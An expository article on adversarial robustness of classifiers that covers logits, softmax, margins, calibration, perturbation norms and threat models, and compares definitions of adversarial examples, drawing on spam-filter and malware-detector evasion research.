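# Adversarial Robustness as a Security Property of Classifiers: Labels, Class Probabilities and Logits

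## A classifier's logits, probabilities and label

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "car", or a PDF file "harmless" or "malicious". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give it the wrong label. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such changes.

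Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get past filters by 2004 at the latest. Research on the same trick against neural networks began in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) showed that small, calculated edits can get malicious PDF files past a detector. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that image classifiers have the same weakness, and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a wrongly classified image that a person could hardly tell from the original.

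Both groups relied on the fact that a classifier computes more than a label. The detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked compute a continuous score and report "malicious" if it is zero or above. Most small edits leave the label unchanged, but every edit changes the score a little, so an attacker who can compute the score can tell which edits help. A classifier with many classes has one such score per class, and the standard theory of robustness starts from those scores.

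### Three outputs and a margin

Suppose there are K classes. For an input x, the network first computes K real numbers, one for each class. These are the logits, and Z(x) stands for the whole list. A logit can be negative or large, and the K logits need not add up to anything in particular. A function with the name softmax then turns them into class probabilities F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where the probability of class i is

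F_i(x) = exp(Z_i(x)) / (exp(Z_1(x)) + … + exp(Z_K(x))).

The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to 1. The label C(x) is the class with the largest probability. This is also the class with the largest logit, because the exponential is increasing and every class has the same denominator. Finding the label therefore doesn't require the softmax.

The letters Z for the logits and F for the probability vector come from *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which proposed defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner (2016) kept both letters when they broke that defence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and wrote C(x) for the label. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) use the same three symbols in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* to document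 IBM's open-source library of attacks and defences.

A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes the definitions concrete. Its inputs are pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂), it has three classes, and its logits are

Z₁ = 4x₁ + x₂, Z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂, Z₃ = 0.

At the point (1, 1), whose true class is 1, the logits are (5, 3, 0). Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 169.5, so the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The label is 1, which is correct. The logits at (0, 1) are (1, 2, 0), which gives class 2, and the logits at (−1, −1) are (−5, −3, 0), which gives class 3.

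A linear example is still relevant to real networks, although they are not linear in this way. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for linear softmax classifiers as well as for deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave so linearly.

One more quantity says how far the classifier is from a mistake. The margin M(x, y) is the logit of the true class y minus the largest of the other logits:

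M(x, y) = Z_y(x) − max Z_k(x), with the maximum over all classes k other than y.

At (1, 1) the margin is 5 − 3 = 2. If the true class there were 2, the margin would be 3 − 5 = −2. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. When the margin is zero, the true class ties with another for the largest logit, and the label depends on how the program breaks ties. The inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit form the decision boundary. In the example, classes 1 and 2 have equal logits on the line x₂ = 3x₁, and for positive x₁ that line is the boundary between them.

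The probability of the true class cannot replace the margin as a test of correctness. With three classes, a true-class probability of 0.4 gives the correct label if the other two probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25, but not if they are 0.5 and 0.1. The true-class probability guarantees a correct label only when it is above one half. This is one reason the margin is still used. Jung and Szyller (2026), for example, compute the margin and its slope in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* to find the training examples that probably lie closest to a decision boundary.

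### What the softmax keeps and what it discards

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, because each exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in the division. For example, the logits (5, 3, 0), (105, 103, 100) and (0, −2, −5) all give probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. A single logit is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the logits of the other classes.

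Differences between logits do have a meaning. Divide one softmax probability by another and the shared denominator drops out, which leaves

log(F_i(x) / F_j(x)) = Z_i(x) − Z_j(x).

The difference between two classes' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, class 1's logit is 2 higher than class 2's, so its probability is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large. Its logit is 5 higher than class 3's, so its probability is about 148 times as large. The margin is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's probability to that of the most probable other class. The word "logit" comes from the two-class case, where the difference between the logits equals what statisticians call the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

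The softmax therefore discards very little information. The logarithms of the three unrounded probabilities in the example are −0.133, −2.133 and −5.133, which are the logits (5, 3, 0) with 5.133 subtracted from each. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) uses the same step to show that someone with only the probabilities can rescale them just as well as someone with the logits. If a service publishes exact probabilities, an attacker can therefore compute every logit difference, and so the margin. The threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, includes which of Z, F and C the attacker can obtain.

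Multiplying every logit by the same positive number preserves their order, and therefore the label, but it widens or narrows the gaps between them, which changes the probabilities. This scaling is usually described by a temperature T, with the logits divided by T before the softmax is applied. The term comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature, with energies in place of the negative logits. The table shows the point (1, 1) at four temperatures.

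| Temperature T | Logits divided by T | Probabilities | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.5, 0.3, 0) | 0.412, 0.338, 0.250 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | (2.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.690, 0.254, 0.057 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (5, 3, 0) | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (50, 30, 0) | 1 − 2×10⁻⁹, 2×10⁻⁹, 2×10⁻²² | 20 | 1 |

As the temperature T grows, the probabilities approach one third each, and as T falls towards zero, the leading class's probability approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher temperature always spreads the probabilities more evenly, by nearly any reasonable measure of spread, unless the logits are all equal.

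In the last row, a temperature of 0.1 multiplies the logits by 10 and raises the top probability from 0.876 to about 1 − 2×10⁻⁹. The classifier is no more robust despite this higher confidence, because no decision boundary has moved. For example, classes 1 and 2 now tie where 40x₁ + 10x₂ = 10x₁ + 20x₂, which is still the line x₂ = 3x₁. Any input that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The margin has grown from 2 to 20 only because the logits were rescaled. Its sign is meaningful at any scale, but its size is meaningful only relative to how fast the logits change as the input changes.

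Among linear adjustments to the logits, only rescaling preserves the label of every logit vector, apart from changes that the softmax cancels. Mattei and Loureiro consider every rule that replaces a logit vector z with Wz + b, where W is a square matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector, and ask which rules preserve the winning class, or the set of tied winners, for every z. When z is all zeros, every class ties, so the entries of b must all be equal. With three or more classes, ties also constrain W. Classes i and k tie when i, j and k have logit 1 and the rest have 0, and they still tie after the logit of j drops to 0. The logit of j must therefore add the same amount to the new scores of i and k. Applying this argument to every class leaves a positive multiple of z plus one number shared by all classes. The softmax cancels the shared number, so the rule can affect the probabilities only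 by changing the temperature.

### Why 0.876 need not mean 87.6 per cent

The softmax guarantees only that the entries of F(x) are positive and sum to 1. The coefficients in the example were chosen for easy arithmetic, and 0.876 is not the frequency of any event. For a softmax output to work as a real probability, the classifier must also be calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, among inputs whose predicted label has probability p, the label should be correct a fraction p of the time, for every p between 0 and 1.

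Ordinary training can push a network away from this target. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log F_y(x), which is small when the true class has a probability near 1. At the point (1, 1) it is 0.133. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces it to 2×10⁻⁹ without changing any of the classifier's labels. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss on any input that the network already classifies correctly. Guo and colleagues point out that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further by increasing the network's confidence. They do not claim to have proved that this is why networks miss the target, but in one of their training runs the cross-entropy on unseen images got worse while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%.

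They measured the effect by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the average gap was 16.53% for a 110-layer network and 4.85% for a five-layer network of a 1990s design. A single temperature, chosen on held-out images, cut the 110-layer network's gap to 1.26% without changing any labels. Adjusting its logits with a full matrix, which meant fitting about ten thousand numbers, raised the gap to 25.49%. Those networks are old, but Mattei and Loureiro still describe overconfidence as widely reported in 2026.

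Better calibration would not make a classifier's confidence safe to rely on under attack. Calibration is an average over inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test data, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that networks tend to misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence.

### Measuring the size of a change

An adversarial example involves a "slight" change, and the theory needs a number for that. Most work takes it from the difference v between the changed input and the original, a list of numbers with one entry per coordinate (for an image, one per pixel or colour value). Carlini and Wagner set out the three measures in common use:

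- The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of v₁² + … + vₙ².
- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate.

L2 and L∞ belong to a family of norms that measure the size of a change v as (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p), where L∞ is the limit as p grows. L0 counts the nonzero entries of v. It is often called a norm, but it isn't one, because doubling v would double any norm and leaves this count the same.

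The L0, L2 and L∞ measures of a change to an image can differ greatly. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 by all three measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of size 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three is a perfect measure of what people perceive, and decline to say which is best.

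Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. One of their linear softmax classifiers for handwritten digits got every training image wrong after changes with an average L2 size of about 1.7, or 0.062 per pixel (as a root mean square). Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, nearly five times as large, caused errors on only 15.6% of the images. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size, and a classifier that withstands random noise well may have no resistance to an attacker.

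In the two-coordinate example, suppose that class 1 remains the right answer for every input near (1, 1). Moving the point to (0.2, 1) gives logits (1.8, 2.2, 0), and moving it to (0.4, 1.6) gives (3.2, 3.6, 0). Both moves change the label to 2, with a margin of −0.4. Both new points are adversarial examples if moves of this size count as slight. The first move changes one coordinate by 0.8, so its size is 1 in L0 and 0.8 in both L2 and L∞. The second changes both coordinates by 0.6, so it is larger in L0 (2) and L2 (about 0.85) but smaller in L∞ (0.6). Of these two moves, an attacker limited to 0.7 in L∞ could make only the second, and an attacker limited to 0.82 in L2 could make only the first.

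## What makes robustness a security property

Engineers usually estimate how often a classifier fails by testing it on randomly drawn inputs, which can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, and a 95% chance would require about three billion tests. An attacker may need far fewer because they search for the failure instead of testing at random. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) mentions an experiment on artificial data in which a model erred on fewer than one test input in 100 million, yet an adversary could reliably find errors.

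Security depends on whether a classifier makes an error on any input the attacker can submit, whereas random tests measure how often errors occur. If a classifier makes no errors in a perturbation set (the changed inputs available to the attacker), random noise that stays inside the set cannot fool it either. Carlini and colleagues therefore see attacks as a useful test of worst-case reliability, even for systems that nobody wants to harm.

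### Why the claim must cover every attack

Robustness is a security concern when someone gains from a classifier's errors. Spammers, for example, earn money when a filter lets their messages through. Not every classifier has such an attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs, although researchers often use that example.

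This person must also be able to choose the input. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that nearly all learning methods assume the source of the data does not change in response to the classifier, though some allow the data to drift over time. Spammers rewrite their messages once a new filter is in use, so the filter's accuracy on past mail is a poor guide to its accuracy on future mail.

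Finally, the attacker will probably learn how the classifier works. Kerckhoffs' principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. If the defender instead adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of a large network are also a poor key because replacing them means training the network again.

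A defender's claim of robustness has to hold for every input that the threat model permits, and against adaptive attacks, which people design after studying the defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings is a weak test, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. Many attacks follow the gradient, the rate at which a score changes with each coordinate of the input. A defence can stop these attacks by making the gradient useless to them, without removing any adversarial examples. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested some defences against an attacker who did not know about them, but only to show that a few failed even then. Both now discourage others from citing that work to justify such an easy test.

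This makes security a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. Testing can refute that claim with one successful attack but cannot prove it, however many attacks fail. This difficulty predates machine learning. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder reported in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that attempts to break into many different general-purpose computer systems had all succeeded. They knew of no complete method for building large systems without security flaws, and linked this to the requirement being negative.

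### What a threat model contains

No classifier can withstand an attacker who can do anything. Such an attacker could alter the network's weights in memory or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A threat model therefore states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may want the classifier to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the attacker usually wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has little use for the opposite error.

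An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model, to seeing only scores or only labels. In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field, Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the classifier's features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. They doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge at all. For instance, some malware detectors run a program and record what it does. Adding code that never runs will not change such a detector's output, so an attacker needs at least a rough idea of what it measures. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not the other way round.

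The attacker's capabilities determine the perturbation set. For images, this set is usually every input within a distance ε of the original, on the assumption that a perturbation this small does not change the true class.

Without these three statements, nobody can test a claim of robustness. Either any attack refutes it, even swapping the cat for a dog, or the defender can dismiss every successful attack as outside the claim. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in L2. An attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.1 may be worth knowing about, but it breaks the defence only if its L2 size is also within 1.5. The earlier shift of all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L2 size of 2.8, so it would fall outside the claim.

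### From spam filters to images

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their filter adds up a contribution from each feature of a message, such as a word, and labels the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, so the amount by which it exceeds the threshold, which they call the gap, works much like a margin. Each change to the message lowers the total but also has some disadvantage for the spammer, perhaps by making the sales pitch less persuasive. The spammer looks for the set of changes that closes the gap with the least total disadvantage.

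Suppose the gap is 2. Misspelling "free" lowers the total by 1.5 at a cost of 2, adding "meeting" lowers it by 0.8 at a cost of 1, and adding "regards" lowers it by 0.4 at a cost of 1. The lowest-cost way to close the gap is to misspell "free" and add "meeting", which lowers the total by 2.3 at a cost of 3. A spammer who gains more than 3 from getting the message through will make both changes. Dalvi and colleagues also worked out how the filter should respond, and found that a filter designed for this strategy can greatly outperform an ordinary one.

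Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that each side knows everything about the other. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and learns the rest by submitting messages and seeing the labels. They define the attacker's cost as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. If the features are yes-or-no and all weights are 1, this cost is the number of changed features, which is the L0 distance. They proved that against linear classifiers with continuous features, such an attacker can find an accepted message whose cost is as close as desired to the lowest possible, using a manageable number of queries.

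In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) widened the subject to intrusion detection and to attacks on training. They classified attacks in three ways. The attacker may tamper with the training data or only probe the finished classifier. The attacker may want one particular input accepted, or any input at all. The goal may be to get malicious inputs accepted, or to cause so many errors that people stop using the system. They treated it as standard to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

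Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from 2014, after the discovery of adversarial examples for deep networks. But as early as 2005, spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded by extracting the text, and the spammers then added noise to the images to stop the extraction.

Dalvi and colleagues had assigned each change a penalty and let the attacker decide how much to incur. The newer work on images instead allowed the attacker any change up to size ε and none larger. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

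### The objection that nobody attacks this way

Gilmer and colleagues argue that defences against small changes had come to address a game unconnected to any specific security concern. In the usual version of this game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They compare these rules with what attackers of real systems can do, and group the possibilities by what the attacker may submit.

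| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can see | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks normal to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| Any input that carries a required message or function | Spam or malware |
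| Anything | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The standard examples in the literature are weak under this analysis. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Someone who wants to impersonate an employee at a guarded entrance would prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses, because the mask fools the guard as well as the camera. A small distance also doesn't correspond well to an invisible change. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it is a large change in every norm.

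Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It had withstood every published attack of up to 0.3 in L∞. They changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, which left the digits readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. Neither attack contradicts the defence's claim, because the changes are far larger than 0.3. But a website that wants to block abusive pictures has to worry about uploads of this kind, and the defence does not protect against them.

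In the paper's simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they make the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues here and wrote a separate subsection arguing that the total volume of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and reuse it against other models. He suggested choosing a defence by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a robustly trained network was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

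Evidence from practice supports much of the objection. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. They went through about half of the 9,174 pages until they had 100 that looked deliberately evasive. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these tricks requires a gradient, although the researchers acknowledge that they cannot be certain how the attackers made the pages. The sample also excludes pages that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, which a successful gradient-based attack could produce.

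Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook blocks spam. Before a classifier processes the content of a post, other layers check whether a program is posting automatically, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like a normal user. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, extend this criticism to the adaptive-attack standard. They think reviewers judge attacks too leniently and expect defences to be nearly perfect. Their main example is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse can obtain the detection model, and that even an attacker with partial knowledge has seen about 25,000 of the roughly 82,000 record accesses in a week. They calculate that a doctor with 20 patients a day would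 observe 140. They would rather protect the whole system, for example by watching for the unusual queries that attackers make while they prepare. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle as long as the threat model includes the monitoring and the test attacker knows about it.

Whether a robust model is worth using also depends on how much accuracy is lost and how much it costs to train. In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not build one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the drop in accuracy from using the robust model. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, the two models break even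 at z = Ap. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs from attackers, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the cost of training it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an error caused by an attacker, such as a fraudulent loan, may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one. If it costs c times as much, their equation gives z = cpA / (1 − p + cp). With c = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model could lose almost 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. Their advice is reasonable for a company with few attackers and inexpensive errors, but a bank using the same formula can reach the opposite conclusion.

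### Necessary but not sufficient?

Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on distance match real threats poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails against small changes will "almost certainly" fail against a more realistic attacker too. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the old norm-bounded setting as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness.

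The reply holds if a realistic attacker can make every change the norm allows. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture can alter its pixels slightly or drastically, as long as people can still recognise what it shows. A filter that fails against slight changes therefore fails against this attacker. Robustness to slight changes is not sufficient, however, because the attacker can also make drastic ones, which the reply does not cover.

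Malware is a harder case because the attacker has to preserve what the program does, and a tiny edit can stop it from working. A hypothetical detector counts the calls to an encryption function, a, and the harmless pieces of text, b, in a file. It reports malware when its score is zero or above. A piece of ransomware, which locks a victim's files by encrypting them, has a = 1 and b = 0.

If the score is 2a − 1, the ransomware scores 1. Removing the call changes the input by 1 in any of the usual norms and lowers the score to −1. A norm-bounded test with ε = 1 would count this as a successful attack because it assumes that the true label stays the same, but the program can no longer encrypt anything. Every version that still works has at least one call and scores at least 1, so this detector is secure against the real attacker even though it fails the norm-bounded test. Norm-bounded robustness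 is therefore not always necessary for a malware detector to be secure.

Now let the score be 2a − 0.1b − 1. The attacker adds 11 harmless pieces of text, the score falls to −0.1, and the ransomware gets through, still working. The change has size 11 in both L2 and L∞. A norm-bounded defence would need ε = 11 to cover it, and at that radius it would also have to classify a file as malware after the attacker had removed the only malicious part. A better perturbation set would let b increase but not let a reach zero. Biggio and Roli describe such constraints for real malware detectors, where attackers insert code that never runs and so can only increase certain counts.

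The second detector resembles Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning together with a list of features typical of harmless programs. Raff and colleagues describe how people outside the company reverse-engineered the list, inserted strings from it into malicious files, and got the files classified as harmless. Spammers used essentially the same trick when they added innocent words to their messages. Although Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models, they say that robust machine learning was one of the only workable remedies here. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home, malware authors had an obvious motive, and they controlled the whole file. Every premise of the security argument was therefore true, even though the size of the change was irrelevant.

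Researchers disagree about how much effort the norm-bounded problem deserves. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes moving to models of natural variation, such as easily visible changes in lighting or weather. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), on models that control robots, still calls an L∞ limit "the field-standard threat model". Rando and colleagues defend such problems as basic science. They say that small perturbations remain a largely unsolved problem after a decade of work, and that researchers who cannot make progress on a precisely defined problem have little hope with the vaguer ones that language models raise. But they want each paper to state whether it studies a real vulnerability or aims to improve scientific understanding.

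*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) shows one way to tie ε to an actual threat. Six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on how much noise would escape notice, settling on limits of 16/255 in L∞ and 2 in L2. Someone could gain from the errors in this setting, and visible noise might give the attack away, so it may be close to the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find in 2018.

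## Definitions of adversarial examples and of robustness

A threat model states which changed inputs an attacker may submit. It must also state when the classifier's label for a changed input is an error, and researchers do this in different ways. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed one, C the classifier's label and t the true class. Then x′ is an adversarial example under the definition of

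- prediction change, if C(x′) ≠ C(x), so that the label differs from the one the original received;
- corrupted instance, if C(x′) ≠ t(x), so that the label differs from the original's true class;
- error region, if C(x′) ≠ t(x′), so that the label differs from the true class of the changed input itself.

Under each definition, a classifier is robust at x if the perturbation set, which includes x itself, contains no adversarial example.

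Testing for a prediction change doesn't require the true class, so anyone who can run the classifier can do it. The corrupted-instance definition requires the true class of the original input, which any labelled test set supplies. The error-region definition requires the true class of every changed input, and attacks produce huge numbers of these unlabelled. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) therefore describe this definition in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* as typically not measurable.

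### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose an input is a single number, its true class is positive if the number is above 0 and negative otherwise, and the attacker may change the number by up to 0.5.

| Classifier | Input x | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: positive above 0 | 0.2 | not robust | not robust | robust |
| Mistaken: positive above 2 | 1 | robust | not robust | not robust |
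| Constant: always negative | −0.2 | robust | robust | not robust |

In the first row, the attacker moves 0.2 to −0.1. The label changes from positive to negative, which is correct because −0.1 is negative, but the first two definitions still count this as a successful attack. The earlier ransomware example is similar, because the detector's change of label was correct once the ransomware had lost its only encryption call.

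In the second row, the classifier wrongly labels every input from 0.5 to 1.5 as negative, including 1. Its prediction is stable, so it satisfies the first definition at 1. The constant classifier in the third row satisfies the first definition at every input, although it is useless. At −0.2 it also satisfies the second definition, because the original input is negative and the label stays negative. The attacker can still move the input to 0.1, which is positive, and the classifier will mislabel it.

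The three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and no allowed change alters the true class. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity. It is an assumption about the data that is plausible when the changes to a photograph are invisible, but it may not hold if ε is too large.

The definitions can give very different results even on simple problems. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of random bits, where an input is positive if all the bits on a certain list are 1. Suppose the true list has 2 bits, and the classifier has learned a list of 20 that includes them. The classifier labels almost every random input negative, and changing that label takes about 10 bit flips on average, so it looks very robust under prediction change. But an attacker can make the input positive by setting the 2 bits on the true list to 1, which takes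 about 1 flip on average, and the classifier will almost always still label it negative. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the average is about 7.75 flips, because a quarter of the inputs are already misclassified and need none. A standard learning algorithm produces overlong lists like this for many true lists.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default, and the others as approximations to it when the true label of x′ is unknown. Under that definition a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, which is surely what a definition of error should imply. However, nearly all published robustness figures use the corrupted-instance definition.

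### When the true class changes and the label does not

The constant classifier's failure at −0.2 also occurs in real networks. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too insensitive to relevant ones. An invariance-based adversarial example is a changed input whose true class differs from the original's but that the classifier gives the same label. Someone who edits forbidden content into a picture that a filter accepts is looking for such an example.

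The same classifier can change its prediction when the true class hasn't changed, and also fail to change it when the true class has. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier decides which sphere a point is on from its distance to the centre, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker can shift length into the ignored coordinates of a point on the outer sphere, so that it stays on that sphere but gets the label "inner". The attacker can also add length in the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere, which moves it to the outer sphere while the label stays "inner". Testing only for changed predictions would miss the second attack.

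Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed why a limit on distance cannot rule out both errors on changes that preserve the true class and errors on changes that alter it. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. Norms match meaning poorly, so some changes larger than ε*(x) preserve the class. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of size 19 in L2, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. If the defender chooses an ε below ε*(x), the classifier may still fail on larger changes that preserve the class. With an ε above ε*(x), a classifier that is robust at x must give the old label to an input whose true class has changed. A distance that always ranked inputs of the same class as closer would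 solve this, but they proved that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

They tested the idea on MNIST's handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it by up to 0.4 in L∞ distance. For 37 of the images, at least 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand within the same limit, and 88% of those changed class by the same standard.

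The researchers then tested a network whose makers had proved that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is now wrong for many of these images. Other networks also often disagreed with people. On the images that had changed class within a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did.

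A limit of 0.4 is very large, but choosing a smaller one does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found it at the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in 10 classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they attacked their best network and showed people the images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked test images, so people would score only about 90% on the benchmark. A network with perfect robust accuracy would therefore have to disagree with people on roughly one image in ten.

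### Scores for a whole classifier

To compare classifiers, researchers need to combine the results for many inputs. Write ‖v‖ for the size of a change v in the chosen norm, and y for the true class of x. Robust accuracy at ε is

RA(ε) = Pr[C(x + v) = y for every v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε],

where the probability is over inputs drawn from the data. The change v = 0 is allowed, so an input that the classifier gets wrong from the start counts as a failure. *Lipschitz Thinking* by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) defines a classifier as robust at a point if its prediction there doesn't change, and robust accuracy as the share of inputs that are both correct and robust. This gives the same number, because a label that starts correct and never changes always equals y.

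Adversarial risk is the worst-case expected loss, which replaces the yes-or-no question with a loss L:

AR(ε) = E[max L(x + v, y)], with the maximum over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then AR(ε) = 1 − RA(ε). In training, L is usually a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, because a smooth function is easier to optimise.

A third measure does not fix ε in advance. The minimum distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes its label wrong,

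d(x, y) = min{‖v‖ : C(x + v) ≠ y},

and it is 0 if the label is already wrong. Researchers report its mean or median over the data. The classifier survives every change of up to ε exactly when d(x, y) is greater than ε, so

RA(ε) = Pr[d(x, y) > ε].

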